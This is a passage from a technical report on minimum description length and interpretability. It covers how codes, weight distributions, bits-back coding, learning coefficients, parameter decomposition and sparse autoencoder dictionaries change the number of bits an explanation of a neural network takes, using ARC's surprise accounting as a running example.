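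So the reply holds for big margins and familiar languages, but it does not show that the familiar languages are the right ones. Leike and Hutter observe that requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine. Requiring a group of languages to have short interpreters for each other doesn't help either. By Müller's relabeling argument, if we scrambled the outputs of every language in the group in the same way, their interpreters for each other would be just as short.

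### Codes with no room for an interpreter

The invariance theorem assumes that the languages are universal, and the one ARC used to score its circuit is not. It can specify only gates and NOTs. The theorem's proof requires a string that means "read the rest in another code", and ARC's language has none, so the proof doesn't apply and there may be no translation constant.

The difference in length between two codes for NOTs can keep growing with the circuit. Suppose one code gives a NOT probability 0.5 on each wire, so it uses 1 bit per wire. Another gives it probability 0.3, so it uses 1.74 bits for a wire with a NOT and 0.51 bits for a wire without one. If half the wires have NOTs, the second code averages about 1.126 bits per wire. It is then only 3.5 bits longer than the first for the 28 wires inside the two halves of ARC's circuit, but about 126,000 bits longer for a million wires.

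This can reverse a ranking even when the margin is large. Suppose an explanation lists the NOTs on a million wires and leaves 1.1 million bits less residual surprise than a rival that mentions no wires. The explanation wins by 100,000 bits under the first code but loses by about 26,000 under the second. If the circuit and the savings grow in proportion, both margins grow too, and the codes still disagree. For codes like these, a large margin is reassuring only if it is large relative to the number of things the explanation has to describe.

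We can limit the extra description length from using the worse code by combining the two codes, with the first bit of every description indicating which one follows. The combined code's description is at most one bit longer than the better code's, however large the circuit. A universal machine does the same for every computable code at once, which is why its constants don't grow. In practice, we need a code that combines many codes, though not all of them, and that we can compute.

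### What normalized maximum likelihood settles

Statisticians have a good solution when the codes form a family with adjustable parameters. A simple two-part code encodes the parameter values first, so its designer has to choose how precisely to encode them and which values get short codewords. Jorma Rissanen, Peter Grünwald and others developed a refined version of MDL that avoids these choices, mainly by using the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution.

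For each possible data set x, find the parameter value that makes x most probable, and call that highest probability m(x). These values can't serve as probabilities themselves, because they add up to more than 1 when we sum over all possible data sets. NML divides them by their sum:

P(x) = m(x) / Σ m(y), where y runs over all possible data sets

The resulting code uses −log₂ m(x) bits, the same as the best member of the family, plus log₂ Σ m(y) bits, which is the same for every x. No other code has a smaller worst-case penalty compared with the best member, and the code length doesn't depend on how we label the parameters.

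We can apply the NML code to the 15 pairs of wires in ARC's circuit, of which 7 match and 8 differ. If the family contains every possible probability of a match, its best member describes the pattern in 14.95 bits and the penalty is 2.47 bits, for a total of 17.42. The earlier code, which stated the number of matches first, took only 16.65 bits, but its penalty would rise to 4 bits if all the pairs matched, while the NML penalty would still be 2.47. With the NML code, the NOT explanation totals about 109.6 bits, which is more than the OR explanation's 107.25.

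Another family gives each layer of the circuit its own probability of a match. It is just as reasonable, since someone building a circuit might well treat its layers differently. Every layer in this circuit is uniform, so the best member of the family describes the pattern in 0 bits. The penalties for layers of 8, 4, 2 and 1 pairs add up to 6.09 bits. The NOT explanation then totals about 98.3 bits, 9 bits less than the competing explanation.

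Both scores use the optimal code for their family, but they rank the explanations differently. NML removes the arbitrary choices within a family of distributions, but someone still has to choose the family. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) cites versions of NML for learning Bayesian networks and for factoring matrices, and each of these problems needs its own family. One could combine several families into a larger code, as with the two codes for NOTs, but then someone has to decide which families to include and how many bits to use to name each one.

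NML sometimes needs a further choice to give an answer. For a family of bell curves whose center can be any real number, the sum over possible data sets becomes an integral, and the integral is infinite. Hutter describes a related difficulty in choosing a prior, where the standard symmetry principles work for bounded parameters but give distributions that don't add up to 1 when the parameter can be any real number. The usual solution is to restrict the range. A network's weights are real numbers with no built-in limit, so anyone describing them with such a code has to decide in advance how large they can be.

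## Describing the weights

To describe a weight in an explanation, we must decide how precisely to state it, which values to treat as likely, and how much of the network's layout to assume the reader knows. All three decisions affect how many bits the explanation takes.

### Precision, distribution and architecture

A weight is a real number, so we can only state it to the nearest point on some grid. Halving the grid spacing adds one bit per weight, but it also reduces the rounding error and so lowers the residual surprise. The best spacing depends on how much behavior there is to explain. Suppose that rounding a weight by δ adds about aδ² bits of residual surprise for each of n data points, as it does near a smooth minimum of the loss (the quantity that training minimizes). Stating the weight takes log₂(1/δ) bits plus a constant, and the rounding error adds naδ². The sum is smallest when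 δ is proportional to 1/√n, so each weight takes about ½ log₂ n bits, the same rate as in the BIC.

Every storage format already implies a distribution over values, so the distribution is easy to overlook. He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024) point out in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* that storing weights in float16, a common 16-bit format, amounts to treating all 2¹⁶ bit patterns as equally likely. Nearly half of the patterns for finite numbers represent values between −1 and 1, although the format goes up to 65,504. Float16 therefore concentrates probability on small weights before anyone has looked at the network.

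A more common choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on zero. With standard deviation σ and grid spacing δ, a weight w takes

log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) + w²/(2σ² ln 2)

bits. On a grid with a spacing of 1/1,024, a weight of 3 takes about 17.8 bits if σ is 1 and 13.6 bits if σ is 3, a difference of 4.2 bits. A weight of 0.1 takes 1.6 bits less under the narrow curve, and the two curves agree at a weight of about 1.57. The grid spacing cancels out of these differences, so extra precision does nothing to reduce them. If a million weights really do have a standard deviation of 3, the narrow curve adds about 4.2 million bits.

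One remedy is to state the standard deviation first. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines codes in which the sender also transmits the distribution's settings and counts those bits in the total. Picking one of 16 standard deviations takes 4 bits, which is negligible compared with 4.2 million. As with NML, someone still has to choose the family of distributions, since using one standard deviation per layer is as reasonable as using one for the whole network.

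Finally, a description of the weights must make clear which connection each number belongs to. Surprise accounting takes the network as given, so it can treat the architecture as known, as ARC did with its circuit's wiring. But singling out one weight in an explanation still takes about 25 bits in a network with 28 million weights.

### Different weights, same function

Some of the bits in a list of weights don't affect the network's behavior. Reordering the 512 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. There are 512! possible orders, so a code that records the order uses log₂(512!) ≈ 3,875 bits to do so. That is negligible compared with the storage for a large network, but it is almost a hundred times as many bits as ARC's whole explanation of its 10-weight model.

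Many networks also have a rescaling symmetry. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the function unchanged. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1 does the same thing as a unit with both weights equal to √3. Under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the balanced pair takes 2.9 fewer bits to describe.

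*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses this freedom by searching among equivalent sets of weights for one that an ordinary, unmodified compressor turns into a smaller file. This works when some of the equivalent sets take fewer bits than others. If a code treats all the units in a layer alike, every order of the units takes the same number of bits, so searching for a better order doesn't save any.

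Bits-back coding can recover those bits. As He and colleagues explain, the sender chooses among the equivalent versions at random, using another message as the source of randomness. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a network with 512 hidden units and an unrelated compressed file.

1. The sender takes about 3,875 bits from the file and reads them as the number of one of the 512! orders.
2. The sender puts the units in that order and transmits all the weights at full length.
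3. The receiver decodes the weights, sorts the units by an agreed rule, and works out which order the sender used.
4. That order gives the receiver the 3,875 missing bits of the file.

The receiver now has the network and the whole file, so sending the network effectively took 3,875 fewer bits than sending its weights. In general, if C equivalent versions of a network each have probability P, the net length is −log₂ P − log₂ C, which is the surprise of getting one of them, no matter which.

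He and colleagues applied the method to language models shrunk by a pruning technique called SliceGPT. SliceGPT leaves a model with a symmetry that ordinary language models lack, in which rotating certain weight matrices together doesn't change the output. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has almost 8.4 million free numbers, or about 134 million bits at 16 bits each, so far more bits can be recovered than from a reordering. The method saved 3 to 5 percent of total storage on models from the OPT and Llama-2 families, with a short correction code to repair rounding errors. A later thesis, *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025), reports savings of up to 5 to 7 percent.

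In surprise accounting, bits-back coding subtracts the bits used to specify arbitrary details of an explanation, such as which unit came first. It does not determine which distribution to use. It subtracts the same 3,875 bits under the narrow and wide Gaussians, so the description lengths they give for a weight of 3 still differ by 4.2 bits.

### Codes for whole networks

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced the bits-back argument in 1993 for weights that don't need to be exact. The sender and receiver agree on a distribution α over weights. After training, the sender has a distribution β over weights that work well enough, and draws one set w from it. Transmitting w takes −log₂ α(w) bits, but the receiver recovers the −log₂ β(w) bits used to draw w. On average, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from α to β, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from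 another. If β is broad, the weights need little precision and the net number of bits is small.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how short such codes are in practice. The task was to send the labels of two image collections to a receiver who already has the images: 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10). Each code has to cover the network as well as any errors it leaves. These are the lengths in thousands of bits:

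| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No network, ten equally likely labels | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Bits-back code with Gaussian weights | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

A prequential code never transmits the weights. The receiver starts with a uniform guess for the first few labels, trains a network on them, uses it to decode the next batch, and then retrains on everything received so far. This takes less than a fifth as many bits as the bits-back code on MNIST and about half as many on CIFAR-10. The bits-back result is disappointing because its training procedure directly minimizes that code length. These networks look simple under the prequential code, even though their raw weights make them look far too complex for the data.

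The prequential code implicitly uses the distribution over trained weights that the training algorithm produces. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that the number of extra bits the code uses while the network is still learning is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights under that distribution.

The code gives one number for everything the network has learned, so it is hard to see how surprise accounting could use it directly. An explanation might include the fact that two coefficients are nearly equal. To find the surprise of that fact, we would need to know how often the training algorithm produces coefficients this close.

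### Counting the directions that matter

The rate of ½ log₂ n bits per weight assumes that every weight matters and that no two sets of weights compute the same function, but neither is true of neural networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives a replacement from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models that violate these assumptions.

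The derivation measures the volume of weight space around a good solution. Let V(ε) be the volume in which the loss is within ε of its minimum, and let V₀ be the volume of the whole space. Describing a solution to within that tolerance takes log₂(V₀/V(ε)) bits, so a larger region takes fewer bits to specify. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so the description length grows as λ log₂(1/ε). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and its value around a particular trained network is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

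If both weights of a two-weight model matter in the ordinary way, λ is 1, and describing them with a tolerance of 1/256 takes about 8 bits. If changing one weight has no effect, λ is ½, and the description takes 4 bits at the same tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues also show a shape with λ = ¼, which takes 2 bits.

The useful tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of data points, so the leading term of the description length is λ log₂ n rather than the older theory's (d/2) log₂ n for d weights. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution of the data exactly, which is unlikely for a language model.

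The ratio V₀/V(ε) closely resembles ARC's measure of the optimization that went into a network, which is also the negative logarithm of the share of candidates that would do as well. An LLC estimate might therefore help set the threshold for full understanding in a network too large to analyze by hand. But the estimate would cover only candidates near the trained network. The rescaled copies of a ReLU network form a connected valley, so the local volume includes the nearby ones. The 512! reordered copies are spread across weight space, and omitting them overstates how selective training was by up to 3,875 bits.

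In this theory, replacing the uniform distribution over weights with another smooth one doesn't change λ. It changes the description length by a number of bits that doesn't grow with n, so the change becomes negligible when n is large enough. With many weights, n may never be that large. The description lengths of a million weights of typical size 3 differ by 4.2 million bits between the two Gaussians, and log₂ n is only about 40 for a trillion data points. The leading term would be as large as that difference only if λ were above 100,000.

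Urdshals and colleagues tested whether λ predicts anything practical by compressing Pythia language models, which have from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to a limited set of levels and looked for the fewest levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Models with higher estimated LLCs needed more levels. A straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), although the fits cover only selected stretches of training.

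Other compression methods gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship flattened out for the largest model late in training. When they removed attention heads, the loss curves were too irregular for a comparison. The LLC estimates also depend on settings that nobody fully understands, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates probably differ from the true values. So the experiments support using the LLC to compare the complexity of similar networks, but they don't yet give a number of bits to use in a surprise account.

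The tolerance also matters. An increase of 0.5 nats in the loss is about 0.72 bits per token (a word or part of a word), which adds about 720,000 bits of residual surprise over a million tokens.

### Splitting the weights into parts

An explanation doesn't have to describe every weight for every input. Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components mattering for any one input. The attribution-based version, introduced in 2025, found those few using attributions, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor from the same group, used smaller components and tested them by removing them at random. The group tested both methods mainly on toy models.

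*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to describe, while the whole matrix takes about 2.4 million. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms.

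| Term | What it charges for | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimizer chooses the most damaging way to weaken or remove unneeded subcomponents | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the choice is random | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Each subcomponent that a token needs | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | The same subcomponents again, at a higher rate if many tokens need them | 0.0001 |
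| Faithfulness to the weights | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The adversarial term rules out explanations that cheat by inventing a separate component for every input, tuning it to give the right output, and declaring all the others unnecessary for that input. Such an explanation is a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. It would pass a test that removes all the unneeded components at once, but fail if some of them stayed in and interfered. The adversarial term can be too strict, because a network may contain many idle circuits whose small effects normally cancel. An adversary can remove the ones that push the output in one direction and keep the rest.

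The frequency term has an information-theoretic justification. Storing a subcomponent's numbers with b bits each leaves an error proportional to 2^(−b). If the damage on each token grows as the square of the error, and the subcomponent is needed on s tokens, then keeping the total damage fixed requires about ½ log₂ s more bits per number. This is the earlier rule for precision, with s in place of n. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for powers other than the square, and say they chose the term's form largely by trial and error.

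The term favors splitting subcomponents. One subcomponent required for 16,384 tokens adds about 16,384 × 14 to the sum. Two subcomponents, each required for 8,192 tokens, together add about 2 × 8,192 × 13, which is 16,384 less.

The first two rows of the table resemble residual surprise and the next two resemble explanation cost, but the coefficients don't convert them all into bits. Suppose 1 percent of tokens need a certain subcomponent. On each of those tokens, the minimality terms add about 0.001 to the loss, so the subcomponent is worth using if it improves both reconstruction terms by about 0.0015 bits. But naming it by its position in a list of 10,000 would take 13 bits. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the minimality coefficients as settings to tune and report that too high a value ruins the reconstruction, while too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active.

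The decomposition uses 9,972 subcomponents, and an average token needs 205 of them. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, an increase of about 0.33 bits per token. But some subcomponents that the method labels unnecessary can still severely distort the output in certain combinations. An adversarial search for such combinations reaches a KL divergence from the original model's output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps.

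### Which description should be short?

The subcomponents give a shorter description of what happens on one token, but may not give a shorter description of all the weights. The full list of 9,972 subcomponents contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many come from the larger matrices, and the matrices they replace contain 28 million. Describing what happens on one token takes only 205 subcomponents, which contain at most about 790,000 numbers.

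Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the network's computation, including what its nonlinear parts do, but their method shortens the description of the weights that each input uses. They call the length of that description "merely a proxy measure" and say they have no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Two decompositions could use equally many numbers while one involves much more complicated interactions between its parts. Sparse autoencoders instead shorten a description of the activations.

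The choice of description also determines what counts as a part. A mechanism may span several weight matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components by minimizing

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens that need group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. Each use of a group adds log₂ k bits for its name, plus α for every subcomponent in it. Merging two groups reduces the bits used for names, but a token that needs only one of the subcomponents then adds α for both.

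For two equally common subcomponents, merging lowers the total when

α < (c/(1 − c)) × ½ log₂ k

where c is the probability that a token needs one of them given that it needs the other. With 9,972 groups, setting α to 1 merges pairs that occur together more than about 13 percent of the time. At 10 the threshold is 60 percent, and at 100 it is 94 percent. If α were the literal number of bits in a subcomponent at 16 bits per number, it would be at least 24,000, and almost nothing would merge. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the subcomponents were fairly easy to interpret individually.

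This formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the components, because they are described only once and those bits become negligible over a large dataset. Surprise accounting includes those bits as the surprise of the explanation. The formula does count the bits needed to name the relevant components, but these might add nothing in surprise accounting if the explanation includes a rule for working out from the input which components matter. The best grouping for someone reading about one token at a time could therefore score worse than another under ARC's method.

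### The distribution behind ARC's 40 bits

ARC's account of its 10-weight network is the clearest case of surprise accounting applied to trained weights. The network takes two numbers in sequence and has two hidden ReLU units. Two weights connect the input to these units, four connect the units among themselves, and four connect them to the outputs. ARC rescales the input weights to +1 and −1 and applies its four size checks to the weights among the units.

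The post doesn't specify a distribution over weights, but counting one bit for each sign and each size check implies that either sign is equally likely and that each of the four weights checked for size is as likely to be above 1 as below it. By our own calculations, not ARC's, if all 10 weights were independent draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the four size checks together would take about 6.1 bits, compared with ARC's 4. With a standard deviation of 3, they would take about 5.6 bits. Either distribution would change the total of 40 bits only slightly.

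A much narrower distribution would make the trained weights more surprising. In the trained network, the two weights that connect the hidden units to each other both exceed 1 after rescaling. Rescaling multiplies one of them by some ratio and divides the other by it, which leaves their product unchanged, so the original product must also have exceeded 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a product that large has a surprise of at least 144 bits. If the distribution only allowed weights between −0.7 and 0.7, a common starting range for a network this small, the product could never exceed 0.5, and the surprise would be infinite.

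These changes would also affect the other side of ARC's test. Under a narrow distribution, networks as accurate as this one are rarer, so training counts as more bits of optimization. ARC's comparison makes sense only if it uses the same distribution for both numbers.

Swapping the two hidden units gives an equivalent network with a different pattern of signs, so the total could also fall by 1 bit, to 39.

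The 22 bits for near-equal coefficients depend on precision, which the network's behavior determines in this case. The network errs when its two inputs fall between the line where they are equal and the boundary where its answer changes. If the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, that region covers about one part in 2π × 2¹¹ of the plane, which matches the observed error rate.

ARC's 32-weight model, which is 98.5 percent accurate, is so deep that checking every region does not adequately explain it. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce both the computation and the surprise. Unlike an exact symmetry, which holds for any weights, an approximate symmetry is specific to these weights, so it takes bits to notice.

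For the 432-weight model, which has 16 hidden units and is right 95.3 percent of the time, ARC found that units 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated circuit, which keeps track of the largest number so far. Part of the evidence is that the 28 weights leading to them from the other units are close to zero. If "close" means within 0.05, this fact takes about 130 bits under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and about 66 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the order of the units doesn't matter, we can subtract up to 7.9 bits, because the same circuit could have appeared in any of 240 ordered pairs of units.

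ARC extended the circuit to five units, each of which computes a recognizable quantity, such as the largest number seen so far excluding one of the recent inputs. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC has not matched them to quantities as simple.

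## Describing the features

ARC could describe parts of its 432-weight model one hidden unit at a time. This rarely works for language models, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features that span many units. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, represents a token at each layer with 768 numbers, called activations. A feature is therefore a direction in a 768-dimensional space. The directions an explanation uses make up its dictionary, which is the main part of its description language for activations.

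### From activations to short messages

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a dictionary. For each token, the sender reports which entries are active and how strongly. The receiver multiplies each active entry by its strength and adds up the results, which gives approximately the original activations. If only 40 of 25,000 entries are active, this message can be much shorter than a list of 768 numbers. A full code also has to cover the dictionary and the remaining error:

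total bits = dictionary + sum over tokens of (which features + how strongly + correction)

The sender transmits the dictionary once and the other three parts for every token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of this kind. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

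x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations x into a list of strengths f(x), and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder uses the strengths to compute x̂, its approximation of x. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)), where S is larger when more features are active or their strengths are greater. Some versions drop S and keep only the k largest strengths.

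The squared error stands in for the correction and S for the rest of the message, but λ doesn't convert them into bits. The loss has no term for the dictionary, whose size is fixed before training.

### Eight colors and eight shapes

The following calculation is original but enlarges a three-color, three-shape example from Leask and colleagues. A network's inputs are objects that each have one of 8 colors and one of 8 shapes, with all 64 combinations equally likely. The network represents each object as a vector of 64 numbers, the sum of a color vector and a shape vector.

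A factored dictionary has 16 entries, one for each color and one for each shape, and two of them are active for every object. A joint dictionary has 64 entries, one for each combination, such as "red square", and only one is active for every object. Both reproduce the activations exactly, and the feature strengths never vary, so neither needs bits for strengths or corrections. Counting active features favors the joint dictionary, and so would training an SAE with room for 64 entries.

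Counting bits instead favors the factored code. If every message has one slot for a color and one for a shape, both codes take 6 bits per object (3 + 3 for the factored code and log₂ 64 for the joint code). At 8 bits per coordinate, each dictionary entry takes 64 × 8 = 512 bits, so the factored dictionary takes 8,192 bits and the joint one 32,768. The total description is therefore 24,576 bits shorter with the factored code, however many objects there are.

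The slots are part of the language. Without them, the sender must pick two of 16 entries. There are 120 such pairs, including 56 that never occur because they combine two colors or two shapes, so each object takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.91 bits. The extra 0.91 bits per object cancel the factored dictionary's advantage after about 27,000 objects, and the joint dictionary has the lower total from then on.

An explanation could add the missing rule. Specifying which 8 of the 16 entries are colors takes at most 13.7 bits, and the shorter messages make up for this after 16 objects. But the language must be able to express a rule like "exactly one from each group", and an ordinary SAE has no way to include one.

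The result also depends on how the code treats relationships between features. If knowing an object's color saves 0.1 bits on its shape, the joint dictionary gets this saving automatically by giving common combinations shorter codewords. A factored code that treats the slots as independent misses the saving, so its total description becomes longer than the joint dictionary's after about 246,000 objects. It could get the saving by including a table of the probability of each shape given each color. The table takes 512 bits at 8 bits per probability, the same as a single dictionary entry.

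### Choosing an SAE by description length

Ramírez and Sapiro applied MDL to older dictionary methods in 2012. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found in synthetic experiments that "bounces" in entropy marked the dictionary sizes with the correct number of features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use description length to choose among SAEs. They fix a tolerance for the reconstruction error and train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it. They round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, count the bits in the messages, and call the SAE with the shortest messages the MDL-SAE. They don't count the correction because every candidate has about the same error. They also leave out the dictionary because its length is fixed, while the total length of the messages grows with the data.

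They add a condition for interpretability, which they call independent additivity: a reader must be able to understand each feature without reference to the others, so that the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations. The length of a message is then a sum over features too. With L₀ active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, it is at most about

L₀(B + log₂ D)

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7-bit strengths, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible 128-token text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this code, but they multiply by the 7 bits where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, so the SAE's messages are still the shortest, but by only about 600 bits. A much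 better reason to reject the extreme dictionary is that it has 50,257¹²⁸ entries, which the calculation doesn't count.

They acknowledge that the comparison with direct transmission is slightly unfair, because the SAE captures only 93 percent of the variance in the activations. As a rough estimate, if the remaining error looks like a scaled-down copy of the activations, correcting it takes ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 fewer bits per coordinate than sending the activations directly. That saves about 1,470 bits over 768 coordinates, but the SAE's message takes 1,405, so with the correction included, the SAE shortens the code by only about 70 bits per token.

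Leaving out the dictionary is reasonable for a large dataset but not for a small one. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or 134 million bits at 7 bits each. Spread over 300 million tokens, this is less than half a bit per token. For an explanation of a behavior on 10,000 tokens, the whole dictionary would add about 13,400 bits per token, although the explanation might need only a few of the entries.

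Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on the MNIST handwritten digits. The features looked like small fragments or points when the dictionary was narrow and many features were active, and like whole digits from the dataset when it was wide and few were active. The shortest messages came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is sensible, but it comes from one small dataset and from visual inspection. The number of bits needed to describe the dictionary isn't clearly negligible here either, since at 5 bits per pixel, every thousand features would add about 65 bits per image when spread over MNIST's 60,000 training images.

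Both of their ways of counting bits work for the colors and shapes. In the third row below, every entry has its own on-off signal, coded at its average surprise. The fourth row uses the formula with 7-bit strengths. The last column includes the dictionary.

| How the code describes an object | Factored, bits per object | Joint, bits per object | When the joint dictionary has the lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
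| One color slot and one shape slot | 6 | 6 | Never |
| Any two of the 16 entries, or one of the 64 | 6.91 | 6 | After about 27,000 objects |
| A separate on-off signal for every entry | 8.70 | 7.43 | After about 19,400 objects |
| A position and a 7-bit strength for each active entry | 22 | 13 | After about 2,700 objects |

If we leave out the dictionary, the joint description has the lower total in every row except the first, where the two tie. The fourth row is especially misleading because it uses bits for strengths that never vary.

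### Feature splitting

A broad feature in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Some splits reveal a real distinction, while others only reduce the number of active features.

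Ayonrinde and colleagues use two on-off features, A and B, to show when splitting features shortens messages. A dictionary can represent "A and B" by activating both entries, or it can have three entries that are never active together: A alone, B alone, and both. The three-entry version always has fewer active features on average, but its messages aren't always shorter. Suppose A and B are each present on 10 percent of tokens. If they are independent, the two-entry code averages 0.938 bits per token and the three-entry code 0.954, so splitting makes the messages longer. If they occur together on 5 percent of tokens, the two-entry code still averages 0.938 bits, but the three-entry code averages 0.859.

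Whether to split also depends on the language. If the code can give B a probability that depends on whether A is present, the two original entries take 0.848 bits in the second case. Splitting is then unnecessary because the code already accounts for the relationship without a new entry.

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a similar code for hierarchical features, which specifies whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is active. If 10 percent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, this code uses 0.569 bits per token, slightly less than the 0.573 needed for separate "bird" and "other animal" features. Counting active features would instead favor the separate features, which average 0.10 active per token rather than 0.15.

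Later work has not settled on one way to count. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses the number of active features as the length of the message and treats the dictionary as "shared infrastructure" that adds nothing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the strengths. In the color-and-shape example, both measures favor the joint dictionary. (If the color and shape vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the strengths sum to 2 for the factored dictionary and 1.41 for the joint one, with all entries scaled to length 1.)

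*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes a term for the dictionary, the sum of each entry's largest strength. That sum is 16 for the factored dictionary and about 90.5 for the joint one. The joint dictionary has the lower total after about 127/λ₁ objects, where λ₁ is the weight on the strengths. That is about 127 objects if λ₁ is 1 and 127,000 if it is 0.001, so the choice of λ₁ affects which dictionary has the lower total, much as the choice of description language would.

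### No single best dictionary

A true list of the network's features would settle the matter, and researchers hoped large enough SAEs would find one. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model.

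Researchers tested for completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some overlapped with features already in the smaller SAE and made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed their counterparts. Others reduced the error, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a 768-feature SAE.

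A second SAE was trained on the entries of the 49,152-entry dictionary to test whether its features were atomic. This meta-SAE described each entry with about four of its own 2,304 features. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the entries.

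Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. Description length might seem a less subjective way to choose. A rough calculation, original to this report, applies the formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues to Leask and colleagues' published figures, with 7 bits per number. The correction is the number of extra bits needed compared with the largest dictionary, again assuming that errors differ only in scale.

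| Dictionary entries | Message, bits per token | Extra correction | Total with dictionary spread over 1 million tokens | Total with dictionary spread over 300 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 482 | 1,070 | 1,066 |
| 6,144 | 858 | 198 | 1,089 | 1,056 |
| 49,152 | 958 | 33 | 1,255 | 992 |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | 0 | 1,564 | 1,037 |

Of the eight dictionaries, the smallest has the lowest total for 1 million tokens, and the one with 49,152 entries has the lowest for 300 million. The larger of these two starts to have the lower total at about 3.5 million tokens. The exact ranking of the dictionaries isn't reliable, because a code that ignores the order of 40 active features would save about 159 bits, which is more than some of the gaps in the table. But under any code that includes the dictionary, smaller dictionaries will do better when there is less to explain.

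Even at a fixed size, SAEs don't always find the same features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionaries from training runs with different random seeds on Pythia-160M, a small language model. With about 32 active features, five kinds of SAE had agreement scores from 0.51 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The kind that scored 0.51 had the best reconstruction and scored 0.84 on a second measure of agreement, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on the measure. Two runs with the same size, sparsity and error have about the same description length, so description length gives no reason to prefer one run's features over the other's.

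*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the individual features of SAEs can vary between runs while the subspaces they occupy stay the same. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. The evidence suggests a description language whose basic unit is a subspace, so that an explanation needn't specify an arbitrary set of directions within it.

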